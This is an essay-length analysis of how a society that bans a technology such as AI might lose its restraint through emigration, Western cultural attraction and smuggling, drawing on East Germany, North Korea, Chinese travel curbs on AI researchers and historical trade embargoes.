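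*The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall* (Tietzel and Weber, 1994) argues that the communist governments of Eastern Europe could not have suppressed opposition effectively without banning emigration. A threat of demotion, for instance, means little to someone who can take a train to West Berlin. An open border lets some opponents leave, but it also weakens the government's control over everyone else.

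### The Berlin Wall

East Germany made emigration illegal in 1952 and fenced its border with West Germany, but people could still cross in Berlin. Early on, about 250,000 people a year, or roughly 1.4% of the population, left for West Germany, according to official statistics that Lueders found in the archives. After the Wall went up in August 1961, emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year. Most of those allowed to leave were people the state saw as a burden, such as pensioners and the sick.

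Researchers have identified at least 140 people who died at the Berlin Wall, 101 of them while trying to escape. Others drowned in the Baltic or died on the much longer border between the two Germanys. By 1989 East Germany had more than 40,000 border troops and about 91,000 full-time Stasi secret police for a population of 16 million. Together they made up around 1.5% of the workforce, and the Stasi had many other duties. Counting labour alone, the Wall therefore used little compared with what it saved, because it stopped East Germany from losing nearly 1.5% of its people every year.

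The political damage was greater. The government called the Wall a defence against fascism, but it was plainly there to stop East Germans from leaving. The government could no longer point to the people who stayed as evidence that they preferred socialism. The closed border also led West Germany to bargain for people's release. Between 1963 and 1989 it paid more than 3 billion marks to free about 33,000 political prisoners, many of whom were in jail for trying to escape.

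### Letting some people go

By 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy. Western countries had cut off credit to the Soviet bloc after the crackdown on Poland's Solidarity movement, and West Germany offered two loans of a billion marks each on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted an arms agreement with the West, also pressed East Germany for concessions. That September the East German government allowed anyone with family abroad to apply to leave.

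First-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, partly because people cited very distant relatives. Over the next two years, 65,200 more people left than would have left at the earlier rate. Two-fifths of emigrants had been pensioners before the reform, but in the first half of 1984 three-quarters were of working age.

Officials hoped to get rid of criminals and opponents, and the application process helped identify them. Officials usually refused a first request, and applicants could lose their jobs or university places, so only determined people persisted. Some applicants broke the law on purpose to convince the authorities they were not worth keeping.

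Lueders studied what happened in the places these people left, using crime records for eight years between 1976 and 1989. The study compared counties where emigration in 1984 was above the median with counties where it was below. This is a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

effect = (high after − high before) − (low after − low before)

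If border offences rose from 20 to 70 in a typical high-emigration county and from 20 to 30 in a low-emigration one, the estimated effect would be 50 minus 10, or 40. The subtraction removes lasting differences between counties and anything that affected all of them equally. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the emigration. Ordinary crime and border offences had moved in parallel before the reform, which supports that assumption.

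| Change in high-emigration counties relative to the others | 1985 | Whole period after 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crimes | −5.7% | −9.2% |
| Border offences | −15% | more than +200% |
| Other political crimes | −12.7% | no clear change |

Emigration worked as a safety valve for a year or two. From 1987, border offences rose sharply. Nationally, they rose from about 5,000 a year before the emigration wave to more than 13,200 afterwards. Petitions about exit visas also rose by about half in high-emigration counties relative to other counties.

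Lueders argues that the departures made more people want to leave. Families had a reason to follow relatives who had left, and neighbours learned that defying the state could get them out too. An internal government report estimated that every exit produced one or two new applicants. At that rate, letting people go would never shorten the queue and could lengthen it by one person per departure.

The evidence on border offences is stronger than the evidence on ordinary crime. The fall in ordinary crime does not hold up when Lueders adjusts for population, so it may only reflect a smaller population. Stricter policing probably doesn't explain the rise in border offences, because successful escapes increased too. But the counties that lost the most people were not a random sample. The residents who stayed may have had more relatives in the West, and so reacted more strongly to later events such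 as Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union.

### How exit and voice combined in 1989

In May 1989 Hungary's reforming government began dismantling its border fence with Austria, and in September it let East Germans through. Tens of thousands left within weeks. Protest in East Germany grew, although Hirschman's original theory implied that the departures would weaken it. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig went from about 1,000 people in early September to about 70,000 on 9 October, and a month later the East German government opened the Wall.

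*Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) revised the theory to explain this. Exit and voice had mostly been alternatives, but in 1989 they reinforced each other. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out". Others replied "We're staying here", meaning that they would change the country and the government would not get rid of them. People had left quietly in 1984, one family at a time, but in 1989 most East Germans could watch the exodus on West German television and see how many others had given up on the state.

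Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, describes the mass departures as a focal point for protest. Pfaff argues that people in such a closely surveilled state needed a trigger from outside the political system before they would rise up together.

The exodus was only one cause of East Germany's collapse, since the protests might have ended differently if Soviet troops had intervened. East Germany was also unusually vulnerable because West Germany treated East Germans as citizens, and many of them felt more German than East German. Little held the state together once they could leave. Poland and Hungary gave up communism at about the same time but remained separate countries. A society that forgoes a technology would be more vulnerable if it shared a language and citizenship with a richer partner.

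### The Soviet education tax

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education. The tax fell mainly on Jews hoping to move to Israel. A graduate of Moscow State University owed about 12,000 roubles, nearly eight years of average wages. Few people could pay that without help from abroad.

That October, the American senator Henry Jackson proposed denying normal tariff rates and trade credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union stopped collecting the tax the following spring. Congress still passed the measure, known as the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and it became law in January 1975. The Soviet government then withdrew from its trade agreement with the United States. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975. It rose to 51,000 in 1979, then collapsed.

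The threat of losing trade seems to have ended the tax, but the law itself had no such clear effect. West Germany also won concessions on emigration through its loans of 1983. A society that restricts exit therefore gives foreign governments another reason to use their leverage, and they might do so even if they didn't care about its ban on a technology.

### North Korea

North Korea shows that a closed border can last even beside a much richer country. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per head is about 30 times higher in the South than in the North. Yet only about 34,000 North Koreans have ever settled in the South, or 0.13% of the North's population of 26 million. East Germany lost a larger share than that every year, even after the Berlin Wall went up.

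The state achieves this with measures that few societies would accept. It requires permits for travel inside the country and can punish the families of people who escape. During the COVID-19 pandemic it built new fences along the Chinese border and ordered guards to shoot anyone who approached. Arrivals in the South fell from a peak of 2,914 in 2009 to 63 in 2021.

North Korea also depends on China, which sends back many of the escapees it catches. East Germany relied on Hungary in the same way, and its border controls failed soon after Hungary stopped cooperating.

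### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

China has restricted travel for a much smaller group, its leading AI specialists. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI figures to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 important AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that firms were also asking top researchers to hand in their passports.

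Since 15 September 2026, Chinese ministries have also been able to impose exit bans on citizens who break technology export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets no time limit for the bans, and officials need not tell people they are banned if doing so could affect national security. China's internet regulator said the new rules were not aimed at ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

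Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The restrictions may force ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving, according to the summary in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). China could then lose people before they were senior enough for the restrictions to apply to them.

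China is using these controls to compete in AI, but a society that forgoes the technology might use them to keep the specialists who enforce its ban. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that democracies should keep AI researchers through better funding and a sense of civic purpose. Funding would do less to keep researchers whose main work had become illegal, though some might stay to help enforce a ban they believed in.

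### The right to leave

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) states that everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on the states that ratify it, but allows restrictions that are necessary for purposes such as national security or public health. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 1999 that a state may not keep people in merely because they know state secrets. By that standard, a government could not stop an engineer from leaving just because they know how to train a forbidden model, though it might stop them from taking a copy of one abroad.

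In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political philosopher Chandran Kukathas argues that the state should leave a community alone, even if its rules are illiberal, as long as its members are free to go. The community's authority rests on their willingness to stay. Members may lose a great deal by leaving, but Kukathas does not think this alone makes them unfree. A community could therefore forbid its members to use AI without convincing outsiders that the rule was wise. But members must have somewhere to go, so the argument would not justify a ban if every other society refused to admit them.

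Kukathas had already made this case in essays in the 1990s, and the political theorist Susan Moller Okin answered them in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that women in patriarchal religious and cultural groups may be unable to use a formal right to leave, even though they need it most. Girls in these groups often get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and learn to see obedience as their role. Even women who could leave might have to give up their families, and Okin thought it unfair to make them choose between their families and their basic rights.

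People who grew up without AI could face a similar problem if they lacked the skills they needed to live elsewhere. They might also fear losing friends and relatives, as Amish people do when their church shuns them. A society that restrains AI could make leaving more realistic by teaching children about the technology, letting them spend time abroad and giving money to those who leave. It would probably lose more members, but those who stayed would have had a real alternative.

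### Taxing people who have left

In the 1970s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a tax on the foreign earnings of skilled emigrants, to compensate the countries they had left. Emigrants would pay it out of their higher wages, so unlike the Soviet tax, it would not stop anyone from leaving. A 10% tax on someone who moved from a $20,000 job to one paying $192,000 would raise $19,200 a year, almost as much as the person had earned at home. The richer country would probably have to help collect it.

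The philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake disagree about such measures in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). Brock argues that a poor country with a legitimate government may tax skilled emigrants or require a short period of service before they leave, since it paid for their training and needs their help. Blake replies that a state has no right to force people to keep serving it once they want to leave. Brock's argument is weaker for a society that is poor because it refused a technology, since emigrants who opposed the refusal could fairly object to paying for it.

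### Is restraint still chosen if people cannot leave?

If 60% of a million voters support a ban, the other 400,000 have to live under a rule they opposed, which is normal in a democracy. With an open border, those who mind the most can leave. If the government closes the border, it takes away that option and loses the best evidence of whether its people accept the ban.

A society hardly needs to stop people leaving if only 3% would go, unless they include specialists it cannot replace. If 60% would go, the closed border keeps the ban on the technology in force, and it is hard to say that the people chose to forgo it. Governments are therefore most tempted to restrict emigration when it is most doubtful that their people consent to the ban.

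There is an exception when people would stay if they were sure that others would. Suppose a village has 40 families, and its school needs 30 of them to stay open. Every family would rather live in the village than in the city, but only if the school stays open. If 11 families leave because they expect others to go, the school closes and the rest follow, though nobody wanted this. All 40 might therefore agree to give two years' notice before moving, which limits exit but is chosen by the people it binds. This reasoning supports a short commitment between adults who can refuse to join, but it does not justify binding their children.

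## Did Western goods and culture bring down communist rule in Eastern Europe?

The Berlin Wall kept most East Germans in, but most of them could watch West German television every evening, and many received parcels of coffee and soap from relatives in the West. According to a common account of 1989, the sight of Western plenty gradually destroyed people's belief in communism until the regimes had too little support to survive. If this is right, cultural attraction could end a society's restraint even if its border is closed. But *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) found that many scholars and politicians held this view and almost nobody had tested it.

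### Promises to overtake the West

Communist governments themselves invited comparison with Western living standards. In 1958 Ulbricht promised that East Germans would overtake West Germans in consumption of the main foods and consumer goods by 1961. The Soviet party's 1961 programme promised to overtake the United States in output per head within the decade. Erich Honecker, who replaced Ulbricht in 1971, made a higher standard of living the East German party's "Main Task". According to Horten's *Don't Need No Thought Control*, by the late 1970s no respectable East German economist could have believed that the country would outcompete West Germany.

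The government tried to satisfy people with some of what they saw in the West. Its Intershops sold imported goods for Western currency, at first only to foreign visitors but from 1974 to East Germans as well. The shops brought in money the state badly needed, but they also showed everyone that East German marks could not buy the best goods. Western money usually came from relatives in the West, so a loyal worker without relatives there was worse off than a neighbour with an aunt in Hamburg. Kowalczuk recounts in *End Game* that many people also suspected the party leaders' guarded housing estate was full of Western goods.

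East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, ordered a million pairs of Levi's in 1978, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *How the GDR fell in love with the West*. These were far too few for a country of nearly 17 million, so state factories made stiffer copies under names like Wisent and Boxer. Clubs and radio stations could play Western pop as long as 60% of their music was East German. Bruce Springsteen performed in East Berlin in 1988. Cinemas showed about ten American films a year, partly because the film industry needed the ticket sales.

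Horten argues that these concessions were one of the root causes of the state's collapse, because they cost money and left little of the party's own vision of culture. The book shows how worried officials were and how much they gave up. Such records are weaker evidence of what would have happened without Western culture, since almost everyone in the country had some contact with it.

### The valley without Western television

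Television was a partial exception. By the 1980s, 85–90% of East Germans regularly watched West German channels, but hills and distance blocked the signal around Dresden and in part of the north-east. Other East Germans called the Dresden area the "valley of the clueless". This created a natural experiment, because geography rather than people's opinions decided who could watch.

Kern and Hainmueller used a survey that East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. It covered 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in Dresden and seven other districts. In Dresden, 5% watched West German television daily and 64% never did, compared with 65% and 2% in the other districts.

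A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers could mislead, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller instead compared Dresden as a whole with the other districts, and then scaled up the difference:

effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) / (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

If average support is 0.13 points higher elsewhere, and the share of people who watch is 62 percentage points higher, the effect of watching is 0.13/0.62, or about 0.2 points. This is the effect on people who would watch with reception but not without it, about 62% of the sample.

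The table shows the results on a scale from 1 ("fully disagree") to 4 ("fully agree"). The last column also adjusts for differences in age, education, income and other characteristics.

| Statement | Viewers minus non-viewers | Estimated effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| Closely attached to East Germany | −0.01 | +0.26 |
| Political power matches my views | −0.01 | +0.19 |

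The simple comparison finds almost no difference, but the natural experiment finds that television made viewers more supportive of the regime. The effect is modest, about a fifth to a quarter of the step from "largely agree" to "fully agree".

Kern and Hainmueller think the main reason was escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and Western television raised viewers' satisfaction with their leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have put some people off West Germany by showing unemployment and drug abuse there, but the evidence for this is weaker.

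The method works only if Dresden was otherwise similar to the rest of the country. It was close to average on most measures of housing, health and employment, and in its vote for the SED in 1946, before television arrived. Few people could have moved to get better reception, since East Germans changed county only about once in 64 years on average. A survey from 1984 gave similar results, including when Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a town in the north-east that also had poor reception.

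### Exit visas and the limits of the survey

People also applied to emigrate more often where they could not watch West German television. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. This is weak evidence by itself, because the rate ranged from 2.4 to 11.8 in districts that had reception. A comparison of counties within the Dresden district is more convincing, although it covers only 16 counties. Between 1985 and 1988, counties without reception averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year, while those with full or partial reception averaged 2.8.

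Some officials had noticed the calming effect. Residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials asked the state to let them keep it. The officials reported that people had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. They had a reason to exaggerate, but the Politburo legalised nearly all private dishes in August 1988.

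The authorities let the institute survey only young people, and older East Germans may have reacted differently. Respondents put unmarked forms into a sealed box, but some may still have hidden their opinions. That would distort the result only if people in Dresden hid theirs more or less than people elsewhere.

Even without Western television, people in Dresden had parcels from the West, relatives there and access to Intershops, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding television where everyone already knew that West Germans were richer. Dresden's residents also knew that most other East Germans could watch Western television, and many complained to the authorities about their poor reception. Some of their discontent may have been resentment at missing out, which people would not feel in a society where nobody had Western television.

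### Wanting more and complaining less

*Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen* (Hyll and Schneider, 2013) used the same survey and also found that watching West German television daily, rather than never, raised the chance that someone had high material aspirations, such as wanting a house or an expensive car, from 9% to 14%. In surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched, the paper found no difference in income aspirations between regions.

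Television made people want more and also made them more supportive of a government that could not provide it. Both could happen because television also gave them something to enjoy. Hyll and Schneider describe satisfaction as the gap between what people have and what they want, so wanting more should have made viewers less content, but the enjoyment could outweigh that. If a good film every evening adds three points to someone's contentment and wanting a better car takes away one, that person is two points more content and still wants the car. Television gave high aspirations to only about five more people in every hundred, while it made evenings more enjoyable for many more.

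East Germans could also want a Volkswagen without expecting protest to get them one. In early 1989 almost nobody thought the regime would fall, so the wish for a Western life had little effect on what people did. After the Wall opened, they could act on it. This might explain why young people seemed fairly loyal in February 1989, yet 75% of voters backed parties that supported reunification in March 1990. The explanation is plausible, but these surveys cannot test it.

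Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, studied what people bought once they had the choice. In 1993, households in areas that had received Western television before 1990 spent no more in total and saved no less than households in areas that had not, but they spent more on the kinds of goods they had seen advertised. Spending on a type of product was 1.5% higher for each extra minute a day it had been advertised in the 1980s. The difference had disappeared by 1998.

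Television therefore seems to have had more effect on which goods people wanted than on how much they wanted to spend. But all of East Germany had Western television and shops by the end of 1990, so people in Dresden had more than two years to catch up before the first of these surveys.

### Television and the protests of 1989

If Western television helped to cause the East German revolution, protests should have been more common where people could watch it. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) summarises a study by Kern that compared similar counties with and without reception and found no significant difference in how protest spread. Kern and two colleagues explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) that they later examined 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. They adjusted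 for more than 20 other differences between counties and again found no effect.

Western radio does not seem to have spread the 1953 uprising either, although observers on both sides blamed or credited an American station in Berlin. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, found no link between protest and the strength of the station's signal, and think social ties probably mattered more.

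Other research suggests that television did matter in 1989. Grdešić, in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, found that West German coverage of protests was associated with more protest during the first phase of the revolution. Gläßel and Paula (2020), in *Sometimes Less Is More*, found that censored reports about the emigration crisis fuelled outrage in the weeks before the revolution.

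The findings may be compatible. News of a demonstration in Leipzig could reach Dresden by telephone or train within a day. If that news encouraged protest in both cities, comparing areas with and without television reception would miss the effect. Dresden also had a local trigger in early October, when trains carrying refugees from Prague to West Germany passed through the city and thousands of people clashed with police at the station. The county studies make a large local effect of television unlikely, but they cannot rule out an effect on the whole country. Grdešić's result is also uncertain, because television stations cover protests more when protests are already growing.

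### Visits from West Germany

A 1972 treaty made it easier for West Germans to visit relatives and friends in the East, and around 3.5 million came each year in the second half of the 1970s. The rules were most generous for a zone of districts near the border. To visit these districts, West Germans could apply for a permit themselves instead of waiting for their hosts to apply, and they could use it up to nine times. They could also enter through four extra border crossings.

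*The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) compared districts just inside this zone with districts just outside it. The two groups had voted similarly in 1946 and had similar levels of protest in 1953 and similar shares of party members before the treaty. All the districts could receive West German television, so access to it cannot explain the differences that followed.

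Districts inside the zone had 13.5% more Western visitors and 25% more days of protest during the revolution. In the March 1990 election, the ruling party's successor received a 9.6% smaller share of the vote there, or roughly one and a half percentage points, given that it won 16.4% nationally. People in the zone were also less satisfied with East German democracy and placed less value on being dutiful, a trait the regime had encouraged.

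Conversation may explain why visits had a different effect from television. A viewer could enjoy a detective series without thinking about East Germany, but a visiting cousin would ask about work and money. Stegmann cites a 1983 account in which a host was proud of having overcome many obstacles at work, but the guest heard only about terrible conditions. In the Leipzig region, more than half of the visitors in early 1974 had once lived in East Germany, so they could compare the two systems from experience.

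The effect on protest is surprisingly large for a 13.5% rise in visitors, even over 17 years. The zone may have changed the kind of visits as well as their number, since the same relatives could return several times a year. The zone may also have differed from its surroundings in some way Stegmann could not measure. Stegmann drew 500 other possible zones on the map and found that differences this large were unlikely to arise by chance, but this test cannot rule out a hidden difference.

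If the study is right, accurate information about a richer society does not necessarily make it less attractive. Western television showed an idealised life, and many East Germans were disappointed after reunification, when unemployment in the East reached 20%. Visitors could have told their hosts about the West's problems, yet their visits weakened support for the regime. A society that forgoes a technology might therefore lose support even if its citizens hear honest accounts of how their neighbours live with it.

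### Uncensored news in Beijing

Whether people use foreign media for politics also depends on what they look for. In an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, Chen and Yang (2018, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship.

Access to a tool for bypassing internet censorship in China changed little on its own. Nearly half of the students who had the tool never used it, and without further encouragement fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research summary from Stanford University.

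Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging some students to visit foreign websites, first through newsletters about the sites and then through quizzes with small cash prizes. These students had almost never read the New York Times in Chinese, but began reading it for 5.6 minutes a week and continued after the prizes stopped. They came to trust the Chinese government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. They were also 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, so foreign news could increase emigration as well as discontent.

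If a student read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this was too little spread to inform most students. They measured students' opinions and plans, so it is unclear how many would have acted on them.

The experiment suggests that a foreign source has little political effect until somebody gives people a reason to pay attention to it. In East Germany, visiting relatives may have provided that reason. A society that bans a technology might likewise be able to leave foreign websites unblocked without losing much support, but returning emigrants could have more influence.

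### Debt, economic failure and Soviet troops

Western culture may have done more damage to East Germany's budget than to people's beliefs. Honecker tried to satisfy consumers with goods and subsidies that the economy could not afford, and borrowed from Western creditors to cover the difference. Advisers warned against this, but Honecker feared that cuts would cause unrest. On 30 October 1989 the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, told the new leadership that just stopping the debt from growing would mean cutting living standards by 25–30% the following year. The German central bank later put the net debt at less than half of what Schürer had reported. But the leaders believed the state was nearly bankrupt, which left them little to offer the protesters.

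East Germany would have had serious economic problems even without Western television. Central planning had left its industry barely able to compete abroad, and the oil shocks of the 1970s made things worse. Communist rule also collapsed in Romania, which had little foreign debt left. Its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had repaid nearly all of it by early 1989, causing severe shortages of food and heating, and was overthrown that December.

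A change in Soviet policy explains when the regimes fell much better than Western culture or debt does. Soviet troops had crushed the East German uprising of 1953, the Hungarian revolution of 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968. In 1989 several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers were still based in East Germany, but Gorbachev refused to use them. Between June 1989 and January 1990, communist parties lost their monopoly on power in all six of the Soviet Union's allies in the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance in Eastern Europe, even though those countries had very different amounts of contact with the West. China's leaders also faced mass protests in 1989, but they sent in the army and stayed in power.

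Gorbachev's restraint does not explain why so many people wanted the governments gone, or why East Germany joined West Germany instead of reforming itself. Many of the first opposition groups wanted a better kind of socialism. *Spatial patterns of Thermidor* (2017) found only a weak link between where people protested and where they later voted for reunification, so those who started the revolution may have wanted a different outcome from the voters who decided how it ended.

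Western prosperity was probably more important to the second group. More than four million East Germans visited West Germany in the first weekend after the Wall opened, and many came back with clothes, coffee and fruit. Gorbachev's reforms were also partly a response to how far the Soviet economy had fallen behind the West's. Western goods and culture were one of several causes of the collapse, but they seem to have influenced what East Germans chose once they were free more than their decision to rebel.

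### How far the comparison goes

East Germans could do little to act on their preferences while Soviet troops protected the government. In a democracy that had banned a technology, voters could repeal the ban at the next election, so a much smaller change in opinion could end it.

In another respect, communist governments were more vulnerable than a society that chooses to forgo technologies, because they were trying to match Western technology. East Germany spent heavily on microelectronics in the 1980s, and in 1988 it presented a one-megabit memory chip that it could not mass-produce. Better Western cars and computers were therefore evidence that the government had failed at its own goal.

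A government that deliberately gives up a technology can tell its citizens from the start that other countries may become richer. They would then know about this drawback in advance, although they might still come to want their neighbours' wealth, as East German viewers did. If the government instead promised that they would live as well as their neighbours, it would repeat Ulbricht's mistake.

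## When does smuggling defeat a ban?

People who can buy a forbidden technology from a smuggler don't have to emigrate or wait for the law to change. Almost every ban is evaded to some extent. Smuggling defeats a ban when enough gets through to undo the ban's purpose, or when stopping the trade requires more than the government is willing to do.

Most well-documented cases are trade bans that governments imposed for revenue, security or war, and some were meant to keep a technology in the country rather than out. They are still useful evidence because smugglers weigh profit against risk in the same way whichever government is trying to stop them.

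### The smuggler's calculation

On average, smuggling pays when

price gap > transport cost + chance of capture × penalty

The price gap is the difference between what the goods sell for under the ban and what they cost abroad. Transport cost includes the cost of hiding the goods. It is low across an open land border, which was a problem for Bhutan when it banned tobacco sales. The penalty is the sale income a smuggler loses if caught, plus any fine or prison time.

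Suppose a device costs $1,000 abroad and $200 to smuggle, sells for $1,500 under the ban, and carries a fine of $2,500. A smuggler makes $300 on each device that gets through. A smuggler who is caught loses the $1,500 sale and pays the $2,500 fine, $4,000 in total, so smuggling becomes unprofitable once the chance of capture exceeds 300/4,000, or 7.5%. If the device then improves and people will pay more for it, the government has to catch more smugglers or punish them more heavily.

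| Price people will pay | Profit if the device gets through | Capture rate needed with a $2,500 fine | Fine needed with a 7.5% capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $300 | 7.5% | $2,500 |
| $3,000 | $1,800 | 33% | $21,000 |
| $10,000 | $8,800 | 70% | $107,000 |

A society whose partner's technology keeps improving would therefore have to keep tightening enforcement. Corruption makes this harder. At a price of $10,000 each, a shipment of 100 devices earns a profit of $880,000, so a smuggler could bribe an inspector who earns $20,000 a year with five years' pay and keep most of the profit.

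Enforcement can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop smuggling, because it raises the price. With a $2,500 fine and a one-in-three chance of capture, smugglers must charge about $3,000 a device to cover their losses, and anyone unwilling to pay that much goes without. A ban can therefore keep a technology from most people despite some smuggling, as long as most of them don't want it very much.

### How evasion rises with the tax rate

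Smuggling is hard to count, but the countries at either end of a shipment keep separate records. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) compared the exports to China that Hong Kong reported in 1998 with the imports from Hong Kong that China reported, for more than 1,600 products. The gap was about 3% larger for each percentage point of Chinese import tax. China's average import tax was 36%, and with evasion growing at that rate, raising a tax already above about 33% brings in less money because declared imports fall faster than the tax rises.

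The tax rate had little effect on evasion at low levels but a much larger effect above the median of 34%, which then tapered off at higher rates. Fisman and Wei think evasion may have a fixed cost, such as a punishment that is the same however much tax someone evades, so evasion is worthwhile only above a certain tax rate.

Importers also mislabeled highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower tax. In 1996, Chinese taxes on closely related kinds of furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap in the records was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed kinds. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, that 64% difference fell to about 3%.

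A ban gives people a stronger reason to cheat than a 34% tax does, though it also makes the goods themselves evidence of a crime. The findings on mislabelling suggest that a partial ban is especially easy to evade. If a society allowed simple medical scanners but banned those containing advanced AI, importers could declare the banned scanners as simple ones.

### Officials who profit from evasion

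Four older bans had very different endings.

| Ban | What it prohibited | Who gained from evasion | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China, until 1567 | Private sea trade | Merchants, rich coastal families, patrols | The government licensed much of the trade |
| Napoleonic Europe, 1806–14 | Trade with Britain | Smugglers and French officials | Napoleon lost the war |
| United States, 1807–09 | Sailing to foreign ports | Merchants and traders near Canada | Congress repealed it |
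| Britain, until 1824 and 1843 | Emigration of skilled workers; exports of machines | Emigrants, foreign manufacturers, British machine makers | Parliament repealed it |

China's Ming dynasty banned private sea trade in the late fourteenth century but often barely enforced the ban. Merchants could keep trading if they cooperated with the coastal patrols, according to *The Golden Age of the Wakō*. From the 1520s, a boom in Japanese silver mining made the illegal trade much more profitable. In 1547 the court sent an official named Zhu Wan to suppress it. Zhu destroyed the smugglers' main island port, but rich coastal families had invested in the trade, and their allies at court got him dismissed.

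The government then enforced the ban strictly between 1550 and 1567. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014) links this period to a sharp rise in piracy. Attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty, especially in silk-producing areas, according to the Independent Institute's *What Can We Learn From 16th Century Pirates?*. Many of the pirates had been merchants, and smugglers who already faced death if caught had little more to lose by fighting.

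In 1567 the government licensed private trade from a port in Fujian, although trade with Japan remained illegal. Many pirates became merchants again. Military campaigns had already eliminated many of their leaders, so legal trade was probably not the only reason piracy declined.

Starting in November 1806, Napoleon tried to ruin Britain by closing the ports of Europe to its goods, a policy known as the Continental System. Smugglers supplied the Continent from places such as Heligoland, a small island Britain had seized off the German coast. Napoleon's envoy in Hamburg, Louis de Bourrienne, took bribes to let goods through, and later wrote that he had bought English cloth to make coats for the French army.

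By 1810 Napoleon was selling licences to trade with Britain and had replaced the ban on colonial goods, such as sugar and coffee, with heavy duties, so the French treasury took some of the profit smugglers had been making. Russia reopened its ports to neutral ships at the end of that year, which was one reason Napoleon invaded it in 1812. British trade had suffered when French troops enforced the ban most strictly, but Napoleon could not keep enough troops on every coast.

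### An embargo that worked too well

The United States stopped nearly all its own foreign trade in December 1807. President Thomas Jefferson wanted to press Britain to stop interfering with American ships, and to protect them from both Britain and France, which were at war. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, found that smuggling did not undermine the embargo. Some goods crossed Lake Champlain into Canada, but the tonnage of American ships entering British ports fell by 80% in 1808.

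Enforcement worked, which made it expensive for Americans, but Britain did not change its policy. Domestic prices of exports such as cotton and flour fell by about 27%, while prices of imported goods rose by about a third. Irwin estimates the total cost at about 5% of national income, with a plausible range of 4% to 5.5%.

New England depended on shipping, and some people there talked of leaving the Union. Its House members voted 19 to 15 for the embargo in 1807 but 28 to 1 against keeping it in February 1809. Southern members split evenly, partly because cotton and tobacco could be stored until trade resumed. Congress repealed the embargo in March 1809, 14 months after it began.

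Smuggling did increase near the end, when merchants expected repeal and saw less risk in breaking the law. This increase was more a result of the embargo's political collapse than a cause of it. A government could catch nearly all smugglers and still have to repeal its ban if the people it hurts can vote.

### Machines and the people who could build them

Unlike a society that forgoes a technology, Britain wanted to keep its new industrial technology to itself. A 1719 law forbade craftsmen to emigrate to work for foreign rivals, and later laws banned exports of textile machinery.

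Samuel Slater served an apprenticeship in one of England's early water-powered cotton mills. In 1789 he sailed to America, reportedly disguised as a farm worker, carrying no drawings or models that customs officers could seize. By the end of 1790, he and local craftsmen had water-powered machines spinning cotton in Pawtucket, Rhode Island.

Machines were easier to find, but Britain's customs service was weak. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a set of notes on the historian David Jeremy's research. An insurer who charges 10% of a cargo's value expects customs to seize fewer than one cargo in ten, so the premium is a rough measure of how well a ban works.

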